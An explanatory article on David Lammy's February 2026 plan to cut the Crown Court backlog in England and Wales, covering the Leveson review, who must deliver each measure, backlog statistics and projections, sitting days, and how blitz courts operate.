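# Blitz courts, prison vans in bus lanes and the rest of David Lammy's February 2026 plan for the court backlog in England and Wales

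## What Lammy announced on 24 February 2026, and who has to carry it out

England and Wales share one system of criminal courts, separate from those of Scotland and Northern Ireland. By early 2026 its higher court, the Crown Court, had nearly 80,000 unfinished cases, some new and some years old. On 24 February 2026 David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, announced a set of measures to reduce this backlog. Some cost a great deal, such as paying for the Crown Court to sit on as many days as it can. Others were smaller, such as letting prison vans drive in bus lanes or setting courtrooms aside for a run of similar cases. Most of the ideas for the criminal courts came from a review by Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge. Lammy could carry out only some of the measures on his authority as a minister, because judges, local councils, private contractors and London's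 transport authority each control a part.

### How a criminal case reaches trial

Every criminal case starts in a magistrates' court, the lower of the two criminal courts, and most end there. There is no jury. Two or three magistrates, who are trained volunteers, usually decide the case with help from a legal adviser, though sometimes a professional District Judge sits alone. The offence determines which court hears the case next. Minor ("summary") offences, including most motoring ones, stay with the magistrates. Murder, rape and similarly serious crimes go straight up to the Crown Court. A large group of "either-way" offences, including theft, burglary and assaulting an emergency worker, can go to either court. For these, the magistrates first consider whether the longest sentence they can pass would be enough, which is currently 12 months in prison according to the legal reform charity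 JUSTICE. If they decide it would be and offer to keep the case, the defendant can still choose a jury trial in the Crown Court.

In the Crown Court, a judge runs the trial and a jury of twelve normally decides whether the defendant is guilty. Lammy's February speech, published as *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, put the share of criminal trials that go before a jury at only 3 per cent. The backlog is therefore in a small part of the system, but that part handles cases of rape and serious violence.

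The first Crown Court hearing is the plea and trial preparation hearing, where the defendant pleads guilty or not guilty. After a guilty plea, the judge sentences the defendant immediately or once the probation service has written a report. After a not guilty plea, the judge works out with the lawyers what they disagree about and sets deadlines for the evidence. The court then finds a trial date, which may be more than a year away.

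A trial may not go ahead on the date set for it. Lawyers say it has "cracked" if the defendant pleads guilty at the last minute or the prosecution drops the case. They call it "ineffective" if the court has to find a new date, for example because a witness is missing or the prison van is late. In both situations, a courtroom booked for days may stand empty. Long waits make this worse. Leveson (2026), in *Overview from Sir Brian Leveson*, argues that delay weakens the incentive to plead guilty early and that some defendants try to put off the day of trial. The backlog is therefore partly a result of its own delays, which is why several of the measures aim to get guilty pleas sooner.

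Listing means deciding when, where and before which judge a case is heard. Each trial needs a judge, a courtroom, two sets of lawyers, the witnesses and often a prisoner from a jail some way off, all on the same morning. Judges choose which cases go ahead and which wait. Listing officers support them and do much of the daily work. The officers work for HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts' buildings, staff and systems.

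### The review behind the measures

Shabana Mahmood, who was Justice Secretary before Lammy, commissioned Leveson to review the criminal courts because of the backlog. The first part of the review came out on 9 July 2025. Mahmood (2025), in *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, said that it dealt with longer-term reform and that the second part would cover efficiency and timeliness. Together the two parts make 180 recommendations, according to the courts minister Sackman (2026), in *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*. Another justice minister, Richards (2026), told the Commons that 135 of these are in Part 2, which leaves 45 for Part 1.

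Part 1 is mostly about who should try which cases, which affects how many defendants get a jury. Lammy accepted its "blueprint" in a statement to Parliament on 2 December 2025 and turned much of it into a Bill. Part 2 looks for ways to get more cases through the courts more or less as they are. It came out on 4 February 2026 and runs to 728 pages in two volumes. The Criminal Bar Association, which speaks for criminal barristers, published its *CBA Response to Sir Brian Leveson's Review (Part 2)* (2026) the same day. It expected to support most if not all of the recommendations, but wanted to think carefully about how the government would apply those on AI and on the disclosure of evidence.

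Lammy's February announcements draw mainly on Part 2, which was published twenty days earlier. They were an interim response that took up a first selection of its many proposals. Lammy did not claim that these would be enough. When Part 2 came out, the Ministry of Justice (2026) had already told Parliament that efficiency alone was "not a silver bullet".

### The measures one by one

Lammy gave the speech at Microsoft's AI Tour event at the Excel Centre in London, and opened by describing a recent visit to a courthouse in Toronto. On the same day he made a written statement to the Commons, *Court Modernisation* (2026), and Baroness Levitt, a junior justice minister, made the same statement in the Lords. The measures below come from the speech and the statement.

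| Measure | Courts | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The Crown Court can sit for an unlimited number of days in 2026–27. | Criminal | Ministers pay; judges and HMCTS use the days |
| Magistrates' courts get money for as many cases as the ministry thinks they can hear, and a campaign to bring the number of magistrates to 21,000 by 2029. | Criminal | Ministers, for money and recruitment; judges, for training |
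| More courts hold "blitz courts", which take many similar cases over a short period, starting in London in April 2026 with assaults on emergency workers. | Criminal | Judges, at their discretion; ministers pay for the days |
| A National Listing Framework sets common principles for scheduling cases. | Criminal | The Lady Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales |
| An AI assistant, J-AI, estimates how long cases will take and flags those that need attention. | Criminal | HMCTS runs the pilots; judges decide what to do with the results |
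| Case co-ordinators, staff with some delegated judicial powers, chase up cases in every Crown Court centre. | Criminal | Ministers pay; HMCTS supplies the staff |
| More hearings take place by video. | Criminal, with some equipment for tribunals | Ministers buy the equipment; judges decide how each hearing takes place |
| A new body watches over the transport of prisoners from the prison gate to the dock. | Criminal | The ministers for courts and for prisons, who chair it |
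| Prison vans use bus lanes in more places. | Criminal | The Department for Transport writes guidance; councils decide; the escort contractor drives |
| A pilot on key London routes lets prison vans turn traffic lights green. | Criminal | Transport for London, with the contractor |
| The High Court gets a new digital system for more than £20 million. | Civil | Ministers pay; HMCTS runs it |
| The County Court, which handles most civil claims, gets more than £50 million for further digital services. | Civil | Ministers pay; HMCTS runs them |
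| Companies that make legal technology get £1.5 million a year for three years. | Mainly civil | Ministers |

AI took up much of the speech. The ministry wants courts and tribunals to use AI to transcribe more hearings and summarise judgments, and software to anonymise court documents. Legal advisers and district judges in the magistrates' courts were already trying out AI summaries. Lammy also wanted more judges filmed passing sentence. On 12 October 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), the government laid legislation that could let broadcasters show the Chief Magistrate's sentencing remarks and proceedings in the Administrative Court, where people challenge the decisions of public bodies.

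The speech and the written statement to Parliament differ on prison vans. In the speech, Lammy said that Transport for London had agreed to a pilot that included green lights for the vans. The statement contains only a line about working closely with Transport for London to reduce delays. The two also give different figures for the country's trade surplus in legal services (£8.9 billion in the speech, £7.4 billion in the statement), though this hardly matters for the backlog.

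The government described its plan to let prison vans use bus lanes in three ways. Lammy spoke of pointing out to councils "the powers they already have", and in his written statement he promised Parliament guidance for all local authorities. The ministry's press release, *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system*, went further and said more councils "will allow" the vans in, which no minister could promise on the councils' behalf. The written statement is the most cautious of the three texts on both points, and is probably the fairest measure of what the government had committed itself to.

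### Ministers pay, judges decide

Ministers do not control listing, the scheduling of cases, mainly because the state brings most criminal prosecutions. A minister who could pick the judge, or move one case ahead of another, would have some influence over how those prosecutions turn out. Instead, section 7 of the Constitutional Reform Act 2005 makes the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, responsible for the training, guidance and deployment of judges and for allocating work within the courts. The judiciary sets this out in its *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026).

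Under an agreement called the Concordat, ministers and the senior judges decide each year how many days the courts will sit and how much money HMCTS will have, as Lammy (2026) explained to Parliament the day after the speech. Control of funding gives ministers real influence over listing, because a judge cannot schedule a trial on a day that has not been funded. The Lady Chief Justice welcomed the removal of the cap on sitting days partly because it left judges freer to experiment with their lists.

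A measure like the blitz courts therefore needs the agreement of both a minister and a judge. The minister can pay for extra court days, but the judge may prefer to use them for the oldest rape trials. If few blitz courts appear, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the cause was money, judges' views or a shortage of lawyers.

In its response of 17 July 2026, the Judiciary of England and Wales turned down Leveson's proposal that judges should normally offer every Crown Court defendant an indication of the likely sentence, whether or not the defence had asked for one. It thought the risk of pressing people into guilty pleas outweighed the benefit. It also declined to test a later date for the first Crown Court hearing, because it had seen no reliable evidence that this would bring more guilty pleas, and it was not persuaded by longer court hours. It agreed in principle to several other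 points, mostly about training, on condition that the money was available, which leaves the decision with ministers.

Prison van crews work for a contractor under the Prisoner Escort and Custody Services (PECS), and prisoners may arrive late because of the prison, the traffic, the contractor or the court's own cells. Councils control most bus lanes outside London. Manchester, Bristol, Salford and Nottingham already let the vans use theirs, so the legal power exists, but a council that would rather keep its lanes for buses can ignore the government's guidance.

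### From the speech to December 2026

Lammy stayed in office for less than five months after the speech, so much of the delivery fell to other people.

- 25 February: Lammy introduced the Courts and Tribunals Bill, which carries the structural reforms. Lammy (2026), in *Introduction of Courts and Tribunals Bill*, listed among its aims an end to the defendant's right to choose a jury in either-way cases, sentences of up to 24 months in the magistrates' courts, and trial by a judge alone for some Crown Court cases.
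- 9 June: Lammy announced further AI plans at London Tech Week. According to *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, judges were already planning to use a tool that finds cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings together.
- 6 July: the judiciary published the National Listing Framework, to take effect on 1 October, along with new guidance on video hearings.
- 17 July: the judiciary published its response to Leveson.
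- 20 July: Andy Burnham replaced Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister and sent ten ministers to the backbenches, Lammy among them, as the Global Legal Post's *New UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham rings changes* reported. Alex Norris became Justice Secretary and took the oath of office the next day, according to the Privy Council (2026).
- 4 October: Norris gave up most of the planned judge-only trials and kept them for long and technical fraud cases. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) put the backlog at nearly 81,000 by then, a record.
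- 12 October: the government published its full response to Leveson. The Ministry of Justice said that it accepted the "overwhelming majority" of the 180 recommendations, outright or in principle.
- 13 October: the Bill returned to the Commons for its report stage, as UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) records, and it went on to the Lords later that month. In November JUSTICE, which opposes limits on jury trial, published briefings for the Lords' committee and report stages.

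## How big the Crown Court backlog is, and what it takes to shrink it

On 30 June 2026 the Crown Court had 80,829 open cases, a record, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). A case is open until the court has finished with every offence in it, and each case counts once, however serious it is and however long it has waited. The total, which ministers and newspapers call the backlog, includes many cases that are not late, and it will never be zero. It was 38,341 at the end of 2019, just before the pandemic. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026), the cases open at the end of 2025 would take about eight months to clear if no new ones came in.

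### The count, quarter by quarter

The ministry publishes the count every three months, nearly three months after the quarter ends, and revises earlier counts as it goes.

| Date | Open cases as first published | As later revised |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 79,619 | 79,446 |
| 31 December 2025 | 80,203 | 80,098, then 80,462 |
| 31 March 2026 | 80,061 | |
| 30 June 2026 | 80,829 | |

The July to September count is due on 10 December 2026, so June's was still the latest at the start of that month.

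The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025) put the September 2025 total up 9 per cent in a year, a record at the time. March 2026 then brought the first quarterly fall in three years, which the Bar Council seized on in *New court stats cast serious doubts over plans to cut jury trials* (2026). But the fall was only 37 cases, and the ministry has since revised its December figure by ten times as much, so changes of a few hundred cases are not reliable evidence of a trend.

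The backlog also differs widely between regions. London had 19,339 open cases at the end of 2025, up 21 per cent in a year. That rise of about 3,400 was more than half of the increase across England and Wales. The Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) lists four regions where the backlog fell between December and March, the South East, the North West, the North East and Wales, by about 1,130 cases in total. The national total barely changed, so the other regions, including London, must have added nearly 1,100. A measure that worked only in London could therefore reduce the national backlog by more than London's size suggests.

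### Receipts minus disposals

The backlog grows or shrinks by the difference between two much larger numbers. Receipts are the cases that arrive in a period, and disposals are the cases that the court finishes:

change in open caseload = receipts − disposals

From October to December 2025 the Crown Court received 29,482 cases and finished 28,812, which should have left it with 670 more open cases. The published count rose by 757, from 79,446 to 80,203. The figures differ because the ministry counts the live cases on the computer system on the last day of the quarter, rather than calculating the total from receipts and disposals, and courts enter some results late.

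The same sum works for whole years, with the ministry's latest revisions:

| Year | Receipts | Disposals | Receipts minus disposals | Open cases at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 98,130 | 103,618 | −5,488 | 33,188 |
| 2019 | 102,487 | 97,373 | +5,114 | 38,341 |
| 2020 | 95,549 | 76,572 | +18,977 | 57,378 |
| 2021 | 95,594 | 93,399 | +2,195 | 59,008 |
| 2022 | 94,798 | 90,124 | +4,674 | 63,142 |
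| 2023 | 107,417 | 102,149 | +5,268 | 67,599 |
| 2024 | 121,659 | 114,237 | +7,422 | 74,472 |
| 2025 | 120,693 | 114,490 | +6,203 | 80,462 |

The backlog grew by about 19,000 cases in 2020, when the pandemic began, and by another 23,000 over the next five years, so the lockdowns account directly for less than half of the growth. The backlog had already started rising in 2019.

In 2025 the Crown Court would have had to finish only about 5 per cent more cases to keep the backlog level. Several modest improvements together might achieve that. Getting back to the 2019 level is much harder, because the court has to clear some 42,500 extra cases while new ones keep arriving. To do that in five years, it would have to finish about 8,500 more cases a year than it receives. If it kept receiving as many cases as it did in 2025, it would have to finish roughly 129,000 a year, 13 per cent more than it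 finished in 2025. The most it has finished in any year from 2016 onwards is 120,135, in 2016.

### Old cases and wasted trial dates

For victims and defendants, the length of the wait matters more than the size of the backlog. At the end of 2025, 21,002 cases had been open for a year or more, or 28 per cent of the caseload according to the Ministry of Justice. By October 2026 it put the share at "almost a third". The median open case was 188 days old in December 2025, up from 90 days in 2019. Defendants who pleaded not guilty and were tried by a jury had typically waited 49 weeks for the main hearing after their case reached the Crown Court, up from 27 before the pandemic.

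Some waits are far longer. On the day the ministry published its June 2025 figures, a London Crown Court offered one case a trial date in October 2029, according to the Law Gazette. The New Law Journal's *Limits lifted on days in court to tackle backlog* (2026) reported that by February 2026 courts were listing trials for 2030. In March 2026, sexual offences made up 23 per cent of the cases open for at least a year, up from 18 per cent two years earlier. These 5,053 sexual offence cases included 2,350 rape cases.

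A falling backlog is only rough evidence that waits are getting shorter. A court can cut its number of open cases by finishing many quick ones and leaving the slow ones, which doesn't much help the people waiting on the slow cases. The backlog can also grow while a court works through old rape trials.

Trials that do not go ahead lengthen the waits. Of the 7,006 trials listed to start in the last quarter of 2025, 42 per cent began as planned, 32 per cent "cracked", meaning the case ended without a trial, and 26 per cent were "ineffective", meaning they needed a new date. The ineffective rate was 25 per cent in April to June 2026, compared with 14 to 16 per cent in the four years before the pandemic.

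Preventing every ineffective trial would free less than a quarter of the court's time, because an ineffective trial does not always leave a courtroom empty. The most common cause is overlisting, which accounted for 26 per cent of ineffective trials in late 2025. A court overlists when it books more trials than it can hear, expecting some to fall through. If too few do, one trial has to wait while another uses the courtroom, and its witnesses and lawyers lose a day. Other causes do more damage to the court's capacity, including the defendant's absence, which accounted for 11 per cent, and an unready prosecution, which accounted for 10 per cent.

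Courts also take many trials out of the list before the day of the trial. They vacated a record 5,788 trials this way in the last quarter of 2025, which the ministry counts separately. Courts vacated a third of them because the defendant had changed their plea to guilty, which helps reduce the backlog if the court can use the freed time for another case. They vacated about one in seven because they expected not to have time to hear them.

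### Where the "nearly 300 years" came from

In June 2026 Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, responded to the March figures by saying that "at this pace" it could take nearly 300 years to bring the backlog down to pre-pandemic levels (Press Association report in Salford Now, 2026). She was making the case for fewer jury trials.

Sackman's number follows from the rate at which the backlog was falling. In March the backlog was 80,061 cases, about 41,700 more than at the end of 2019, and it had fallen by 37 in three months. At that rate, returning to the 2019 level would take about 1,130 quarters, or 282 years. Clearing every open case would take about 540 years, so Sackman must have meant a return to the 2019 level, as the quotation indicates.

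The calculation is correct but almost uninformative. Dividing by a change close to zero gives an enormous answer, and a fall of 37 in 80,000 is too small to distinguish from no change. If the count had fallen by 370, about the size of the ministry's later correction to the December figure, the same method would have given 28 years.

This slow decline ended in the next quarter, when the published count rose by 768 to 80,829. Part of the rise may come from revision, because receipts in April to June exceeded disposals by only 397 (28,234 against 27,837), which suggests that the true March figure was nearer 80,430. Either way, the backlog was roughly flat in the first half of 2026, after growing by about 6,000 in 2025. Sackman's own description at the time, that investment and efficiency were "starting to stabilise the backlog", fits these figures better than the 300 years.

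The Crown Court's open caseload fell by nearly 5,900 in 2018. If it now fell by that much every year, it would return to its 2019 level in a little over seven years. But the court received almost a fifth fewer cases in 2018 than in 2025.

### The official projections

The figures ministers used most often in 2026 were forecasts. *Criminal Court Reform*, a Ministry of Justice factsheet on the Courts and Tribunals Bill, projected more than 130,000 open cases by 2030 and more than 200,000 by 2035 if nothing changed. Officials assumed that the Crown Court would keep sitting for 111,250 days a year and that demand would keep rising as newly recruited police officers brought more charges. They also expected cases to take longer because phones, computers and DNA produce more evidence to consider.

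The "if nothing changed" projection was already out of date, because ministers had agreed to pay for more court sitting days. The Ministry of Justice has a second projection that includes the extra money, and readers can work out the result of a third from the ministry's published numbers.

| What the ministry assumed | Around 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 111,250 sitting days every year, no structural reform | Over 130,000 (2030) | Over 200,000 |
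| Sitting days rise to 117,000 by 2028–29, no structural reform | 113,000 (2029) | 174,000 |
| The same extra days, with the whole reform package from March 2028 | | A little over 82,000 (118,000 fewer than with no action) |

As the bottom row shows, the ministry expected about as many open cases in 2035 as in 2026, even with the maximum number of sitting days and all the structural reforms, including the judge-only trials that Norris later dropped. It hoped that efficiency measures, which make up most of Lammy's February plan, would help bring the caseload back to "sustainable levels over the next decade".

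The Criminal Bar Association objected that the government had not disclosed the calculations behind its forecasts. It also pointed to a different forecast in the Bill's impact assessment, a backlog of 123,000 by March 2030. That figure probably corresponds to the middle row of the table, where the backlog grows by about 10,000 a year after 2029, so the two forecasts need not contradict each other.

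A rough calculation shows how much the backlog depends on demand. In *Crown Court*, a written answer from February, Sackman (2026) said that demand would be 7 per cent higher in 2030 than it was at the time. If receipts rise by 7 per cent in even steps from 2025 to 2030 while disposals stay flat, the yearly excess of receipts over disposals grows from about 6,200 to 14,700, and the backlog reaches nearly 137,000 at the end of 2030, close to the official projection. If receipts instead stay at their 2025 level, the backlog reaches about 111,000. If the small excess of April to June 2026 continues, it reaches about 88,000.

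The number of new cases is not rising. Receipts dipped slightly in 2025, and in April to June 2026 they were 6 per cent below the quarterly average for 2025. The evidence so far favours the barristers on this point, though half a year is a short time to test a forecast that runs to 2035.

The Crown Court's workload also depends on the kind of cases it receives. In the last quarter of 2025 it received 5 per cent fewer either-way cases than a year before, but 4 per cent more of the most serious cases, which only the Crown Court can try. Receipts of sexual offences rose by 19 per cent. The Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026) shows that the number of adult rape cases reaching the court rose from 244 in the last quarter of 2019 to 1,104 in April to June 2026. These cases are more likely than others to go to a full trial, so the court's workload can grow even when it receives fewer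 cases overall.

The ministry also measures demand in sitting days, which takes some account of this. It estimated that the reforms would save 27,000 days a year by 2028–29, or nearly 20 per cent of demand. That implies demand of more than 135,000 days, against a maximum capacity of 117,000. Most of the saving would come from ending defendants' right to choose a jury trial (16,000 days) and allowing longer sentences in the magistrates' courts (8,000). The judge-only trials for middling offences, which Norris gave up in October, were expected to save about 5,000 days.

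Norris insists that the backlog will still start to fall during this Parliament (Lithgow, 2026, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*). He argues that judge-only trials would have been complicated to introduce and would have slowed down everything else. The ministry's figures leave only a little room for the backlog to fall. Cutting 22,000 days from a demand of just over 135,000 would still leave the court needing 113,000 or more, close to the most it expects to be able to sit. A few thousand days saved by better scheduling or punctual prison vans could therefore decide whether the backlog goes up or down.

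### Sitting days without a cap

A sitting day is one day of one judge hearing cases in one courtroom. When ministers capped the number of days, a Crown Court that had used its share might have a judge and a courtroom available but no money to hear cases. Barristers resented this more than almost anything else. According to the New Law Journal, the government capped sitting days at 105,000 in 2024, although the court had sat for 107,700 days the year before, when there was no limit.

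Lammy removed "any financial constraint" on the Crown Court's rate of work for 2026–27, according to the statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 24th February 2026* (2026). The magistrates' courts still have an allocation of 125,800 sitting days. *Government lifts cap on crown court sitting days to tackle backlogs* (2026) reports that the money comes from a settlement of about £2.8 billion for all courts and tribunals, up from £2.5 billion. The settlement also has to cover civil, family and tribunal cases, and £287 million goes on repairs and digital upgrades to buildings. Ministers and judges also agreed firm funding commitments for three years, for the first time.

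"Unlimited" sitting days meant only a small increase. The ministry expected the court to sit for about 113,000 days in 2026–27, compared with an allocation of 111,250 the year before (Sackman gave 112,250 in February). The court sat for 110,647 days in 2025–26, a record but slightly less than its allocation, according to HMCTS's *Criminal courts building on progress rising to the challenge* (2026). So money was no longer the only limit on sitting days, at least nationally, even if the cap still stopped particular courts from opening rooms they could have used.

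Raising the number of sitting days from 110,647 to 113,000 adds about 2,350. The Crown Court finishes roughly one case per sitting day on average, so the extra days might yield some 2,400 more disposals a year, a little under two-fifths of the gap between receipts and disposals in 2025. This estimate is optimistic because the average includes thousands of short sentencing hearings. Jury trials account for 12 per cent of disposals and 64 per cent of hearing time, so extra days spent on long trials will finish far fewer cases. If the court reached 117,000 days by 2028–29, the same optimistic calculation would give about 6,600 more disposals a year, just enough to close the 2025 gap.

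Sitting figures under the new arrangement have been published for only one month, April 2026. *Crown Court* (Sackman, 2026), an answer from June, gives 9,019 sitting days for that month, against 8,751 in April 2025 and 9,571 in April 2024. Because of Easter, April 2024 had 21 working days and the other two had 20, so the court used about 456 courtrooms per working day in April 2024, 438 in April 2025 and 451 in April 2026. The 3 per cent increase over April 2025 is in line with the 113,000 target, but the court was no busier than in April 2024.

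Sackman said the Crown Court's core estate had more than 500 courtrooms in 84 buildings, so at least 50 were out of use on an average working day that April, or about 250 courtroom-days a week. This fits the Criminal Bar Association's complaint that "hundreds are closed every week" despite the end of the cap.

A funded court day still needs people to run it. Mark Evans, the president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the change but said that it needed enough judges, court staff, prosecutors and defence lawyers, and prisoners who arrive on time. Advocates are already in short supply, and 1,123 of the Crown Court's 7,606 ineffective trials in 2024 failed because an advocate could not attend. The government is putting another £126 million a year into criminal legal aid fees, but the ministry accepts that it cannot produce many more lawyers within a few years.

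Judges are also scarce. Leveson suggested using more district judges from the magistrates' courts in the Crown Court. The Judiciary of England and Wales supported this in principle, but warned that it would need money for training and could weaken the magistrates' courts, which have large backlogs of their own. The Criminal Bar Association describes the court buildings as "literally crumbling", and a courtroom with a leaking roof needs repairs before it can host extra sitting days.

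The uncapped year began in April, but there were only 27,837 disposals from April to June, fewer than in the last quarter of 2025. This is weak evidence of failure, because the spring quarter has four public holidays and courts will enter some results late. It does suggest that lifting the cap would not transform the figures by itself.

### Too little money, or too many cases?

The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, accepts that the pandemic sharply increased the backlog, but says the most significant cause is "sustained underinvestment in the criminal justice system over many years". Riel Karmy-Jones, who chairs the Criminal Bar Association, blames a decade of cost-cutting and capped sitting days, and says juries cause neither the backlog nor the delays.

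The government puts more weight on demand and on how the system sorts cases. More cases arrive than before the pandemic, they are harder, and some could go to a cheaper court. The ministry itself wrote of "years of underinvestment" in October 2026, but it argues, citing Leveson, that money and efficiency will not be enough without structural reform.

The barristers' account fits 2019 well. The court sat for just under 82,000 days in 2019–20, and the backlog grew by about 5,000 even though fewer cases were coming in than now, which strongly suggests that the court sat for too few days.

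The Crown Court sat about 35 per cent more days in 2025–26 than in 2019–20, but it finished only about 18 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2019. The number of cases finished per sitting day had fallen by about 13 per cent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Crown Court backlog exacerbated by post-pandemic productivity slump* found that this decline was a major reason the backlog kept growing. More complex cases explained some of the decline, but not all of it. After adjusting for complexity, the institute estimated that productivity had returned to its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2024, yet the backlog was still growing. It concluded that the court would very likely have to become more productive than it was before the pandemic for the government to make serious progress.

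Past governments may still share the blame, because underinvestment can reduce productivity as well as the number of sitting days. A court with broken equipment and too few barristers gets less done each day. The two explanations therefore overlap more than the dispute between ministers and the Bar suggests.

Juries do not explain the growth well, because the Crown Court also used them in 2018, when its backlog was 33,188 and falling. Holding fewer jury trials could still save time now, even if juries did not cause the backlog to grow. People in the dispute have often confused the question of what caused the growth with the question of what would reduce the backlog.

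The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026*, published in October 2026, judged that the Starmer government had made "fragile progress" on criminal justice as a whole, and that sustaining it would take further action and "difficult political choices". Moving cases down to the magistrates' courts is one of the hardest of these choices. Those courts had 380,230 open cases in June 2026, up from 223,577 at the end of 2019. The Bar Council cites an Institute for Government estimate that the government's original reforms would raise demand on magistrates' courts by 10 to 15 per cent.

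## How a blitz court is run, and what earlier ones achieved

To run a blitz court, judges reserve a courtroom for a few weeks and fill it with similar cases, many of which had trial dates months or years away. Lammy expected this to bring earlier guilty pleas and waste less court time on cases that fall through at the last minute, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government to set up "blitz" courts*. Both are possible because most cases waiting for a jury never reach one. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Speech by the Lord Chief Justice*, an earlier Lord Chief Justice estimated that around two thirds of outstanding trial cases would turn into guilty pleas. A blitz court largely serves to identify those cases sooner.

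### Why defendants wait

The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), told MPs in December 2024 that 70 per cent of Crown Court cases end in guilty pleas, but only 36 per cent have one at the first substantive hearing. An MP repeated this evidence in the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Courts* (2025). So in about half of the cases that end in a guilty plea, the defendant pleads guilty only after that hearing. Some of these defendants have not yet seen the evidence or had proper advice, while others wait because they benefit from delay.

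Suppose a defendant on bail would get 12 months in prison after a trial. A guilty plea at the first opportunity normally takes a third off, which leaves eight months. A plea on the first day of the trial takes off only about a tenth, which leaves nearly eleven. If the trial is three years away, the defendant can stay free until then by delaying the plea, and add less than three months to the sentence. During those years a witness may give up or move away, and the prosecution may have to drop the case. A Liverpool barrister who also sits as a judge told the journalist Dugan (2026), in *Sharp Focus*, that people plead not guilty when the trial is in 2029 "because there's three years when things can happen".

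A defendant whose trial is twelve weeks away can gain only twelve weeks by waiting. The early date also gets lawyers to prepare the case sooner, because they have too many cases and tend to work on whichever comes next. The prosecutor has to find out whether the witness will still come, and the defence barrister has to tell the client how strong the evidence is. Defendants in custody have less to gain from delay, since they are already in prison and the time usually counts towards their sentence. This is one reason courts have mostly tried early listing for defendants on bail.

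An early date can also lead to trials that would not otherwise have happened. Leveson, in *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts Overview*, describes victims who withdraw because they want to get on with their lives. If the case comes to court while they are still willing to give evidence, a defendant who was counting on their absence may plead guilty, but if the defendant insists on a trial, it will go ahead. This is clearly better for the victim, even though it takes up several days of court time.

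### From choosing the cases to holding the trials

The Bar Council's response to Leveson's review describes in detail a "Trial Blitz" in Greater Manchester, which ran in two courtrooms for two weeks in December 2023 and three weeks in January 2024. Other courts have done some of the steps differently.

**Choosing a type of case.** Manchester's organisers looked for trials that would last one or two days, which gave them comparatively minor cases such as driving offences, low-level assaults and street drug dealing. Judges in Liverpool looked for the cases most likely to collapse on the first day. In London, cases are chosen by offence, starting with assaults on emergency workers. Sackman (2026) told Parliament that sentencing hearings, breaches and trials without civilian witnesses might come next.

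Most of these cases would normally be at the back of the queue, because the defendant is not in custody and the offence is not among the most serious. Moving them to the front can delay a rape trial. When the Crown Court in Reading began a fast track for short bail cases in 2025, it used one of its eight courtrooms. The Law Gazette understood that this would not stop the court from listing rape cases and cases involving children within 12 months. If courts pick only defendants who were about to plead guilty anyway, a blitz will look successful but change very little.

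**Finding the cases.** The computer record may show the offence and the expected length of the trial, but a person has to judge whether the case is likely to settle. In Manchester, prosecutors and court staff drew up a list of possible cases, and judges then went through it. The Bar Council says this took considerable work from everyone involved, and they could not spend that time on other cases.

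Picking out new cases as they arrive takes less effort. Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2026) issued a protocol in March under which a judge who thinks a case "very likely to resolve" can give it a trial date 12 to 16 weeks after the first hearing. These cases are usually short and have one defendant. The protocol bars courts from using the slots for priority trials. That makes sense if most of the trials listed in them won't go ahead, but it also means a court can have an early date free and not be allowed to use it for a serious case.

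Picking out new cases does not help the people already waiting. In June 2021 the judges of the Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2021) tried to deal with both groups by setting a cutoff date of 2 July. They planned to treat every case awaiting trial on that date as a separate backlog and clear it, while hearing new cases on time. Judges could bring an old trial date forward if that might let the case finish early, which is also the idea behind the later blitz. The plan did not end Greater Manchester's backlog, which was still large when the blitz began two and a half years later.

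For the 2023 blitz, judges held a short hearing in each case before the trial window opened. If the case looked suitable, the judge cancelled the old trial date and set an earlier one within the window.

When a trial is moved forward from 2025 to December 2023, the barrister who had kept the original week free may be in another trial. A replacement then has to learn the case and win the trust of a client they have never met. If there is no replacement, the trial cannot go ahead. The National Audit Office's *Reducing the backlog in the Crown Court* (2024) counted 1,436 trials that courts cancelled on the day in 2023 because the lawyers they needed were not available, up from 71 in 2019. Witnesses also have to rearrange their plans. When the London scheme began, some of its cases had trial dates as late as 2030, and LCCSA's *Assault emergency worker Pilot Scheme* (2026), a notice for London's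 criminal defence solicitors, urged them to watch closely for changes.

**Reviewing the prosecution case.** A prosecutor then rereads the file to check whether the evidence is still good enough, the witnesses are still willing and a lesser charge would do. Manchester Law Society's *Letter to all contracted Defence Practitioners Circulated by the Legal Aid Agency* (2021) describes how the city's magistrates' courts did this. The CPS got any missing material from the police and gave the defence full disclosure. The two sides then discussed each case, and if they could not do so before the trial date, a District Judge called them in.

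When evidence is missing, a sensible lawyer will advise the client to wait, and the case often settles once the defence sees it. The Bar Council gives the examples of a burglary where the DNA results are outstanding and an affray where the prosecution has not handed over the CCTV. An early trial date does not make laboratory results arrive sooner. In March 2026 the Greater Manchester Crown Courts began allowing short domestic abuse trials onto the expedited list even if the prosecution has not met its first deadline for serving evidence. More cases will qualify, but some defendants will have to decide whether to plead guilty with less information.

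**Inviting pleas.** In Manchester, the judge encouraged both sides to settle the case at the short hearing before the trial window, and they could ask for the court's help in doing so.

Legal advice is the weak point. According to the Bar Council, barristers are not paid for a conference with a client and have to fit it around paid days in court, so it often happens on the day of the hearing. A defendant in prison may get 15 minutes by video, which the Bar Council thinks is enough only for a straightforward case.

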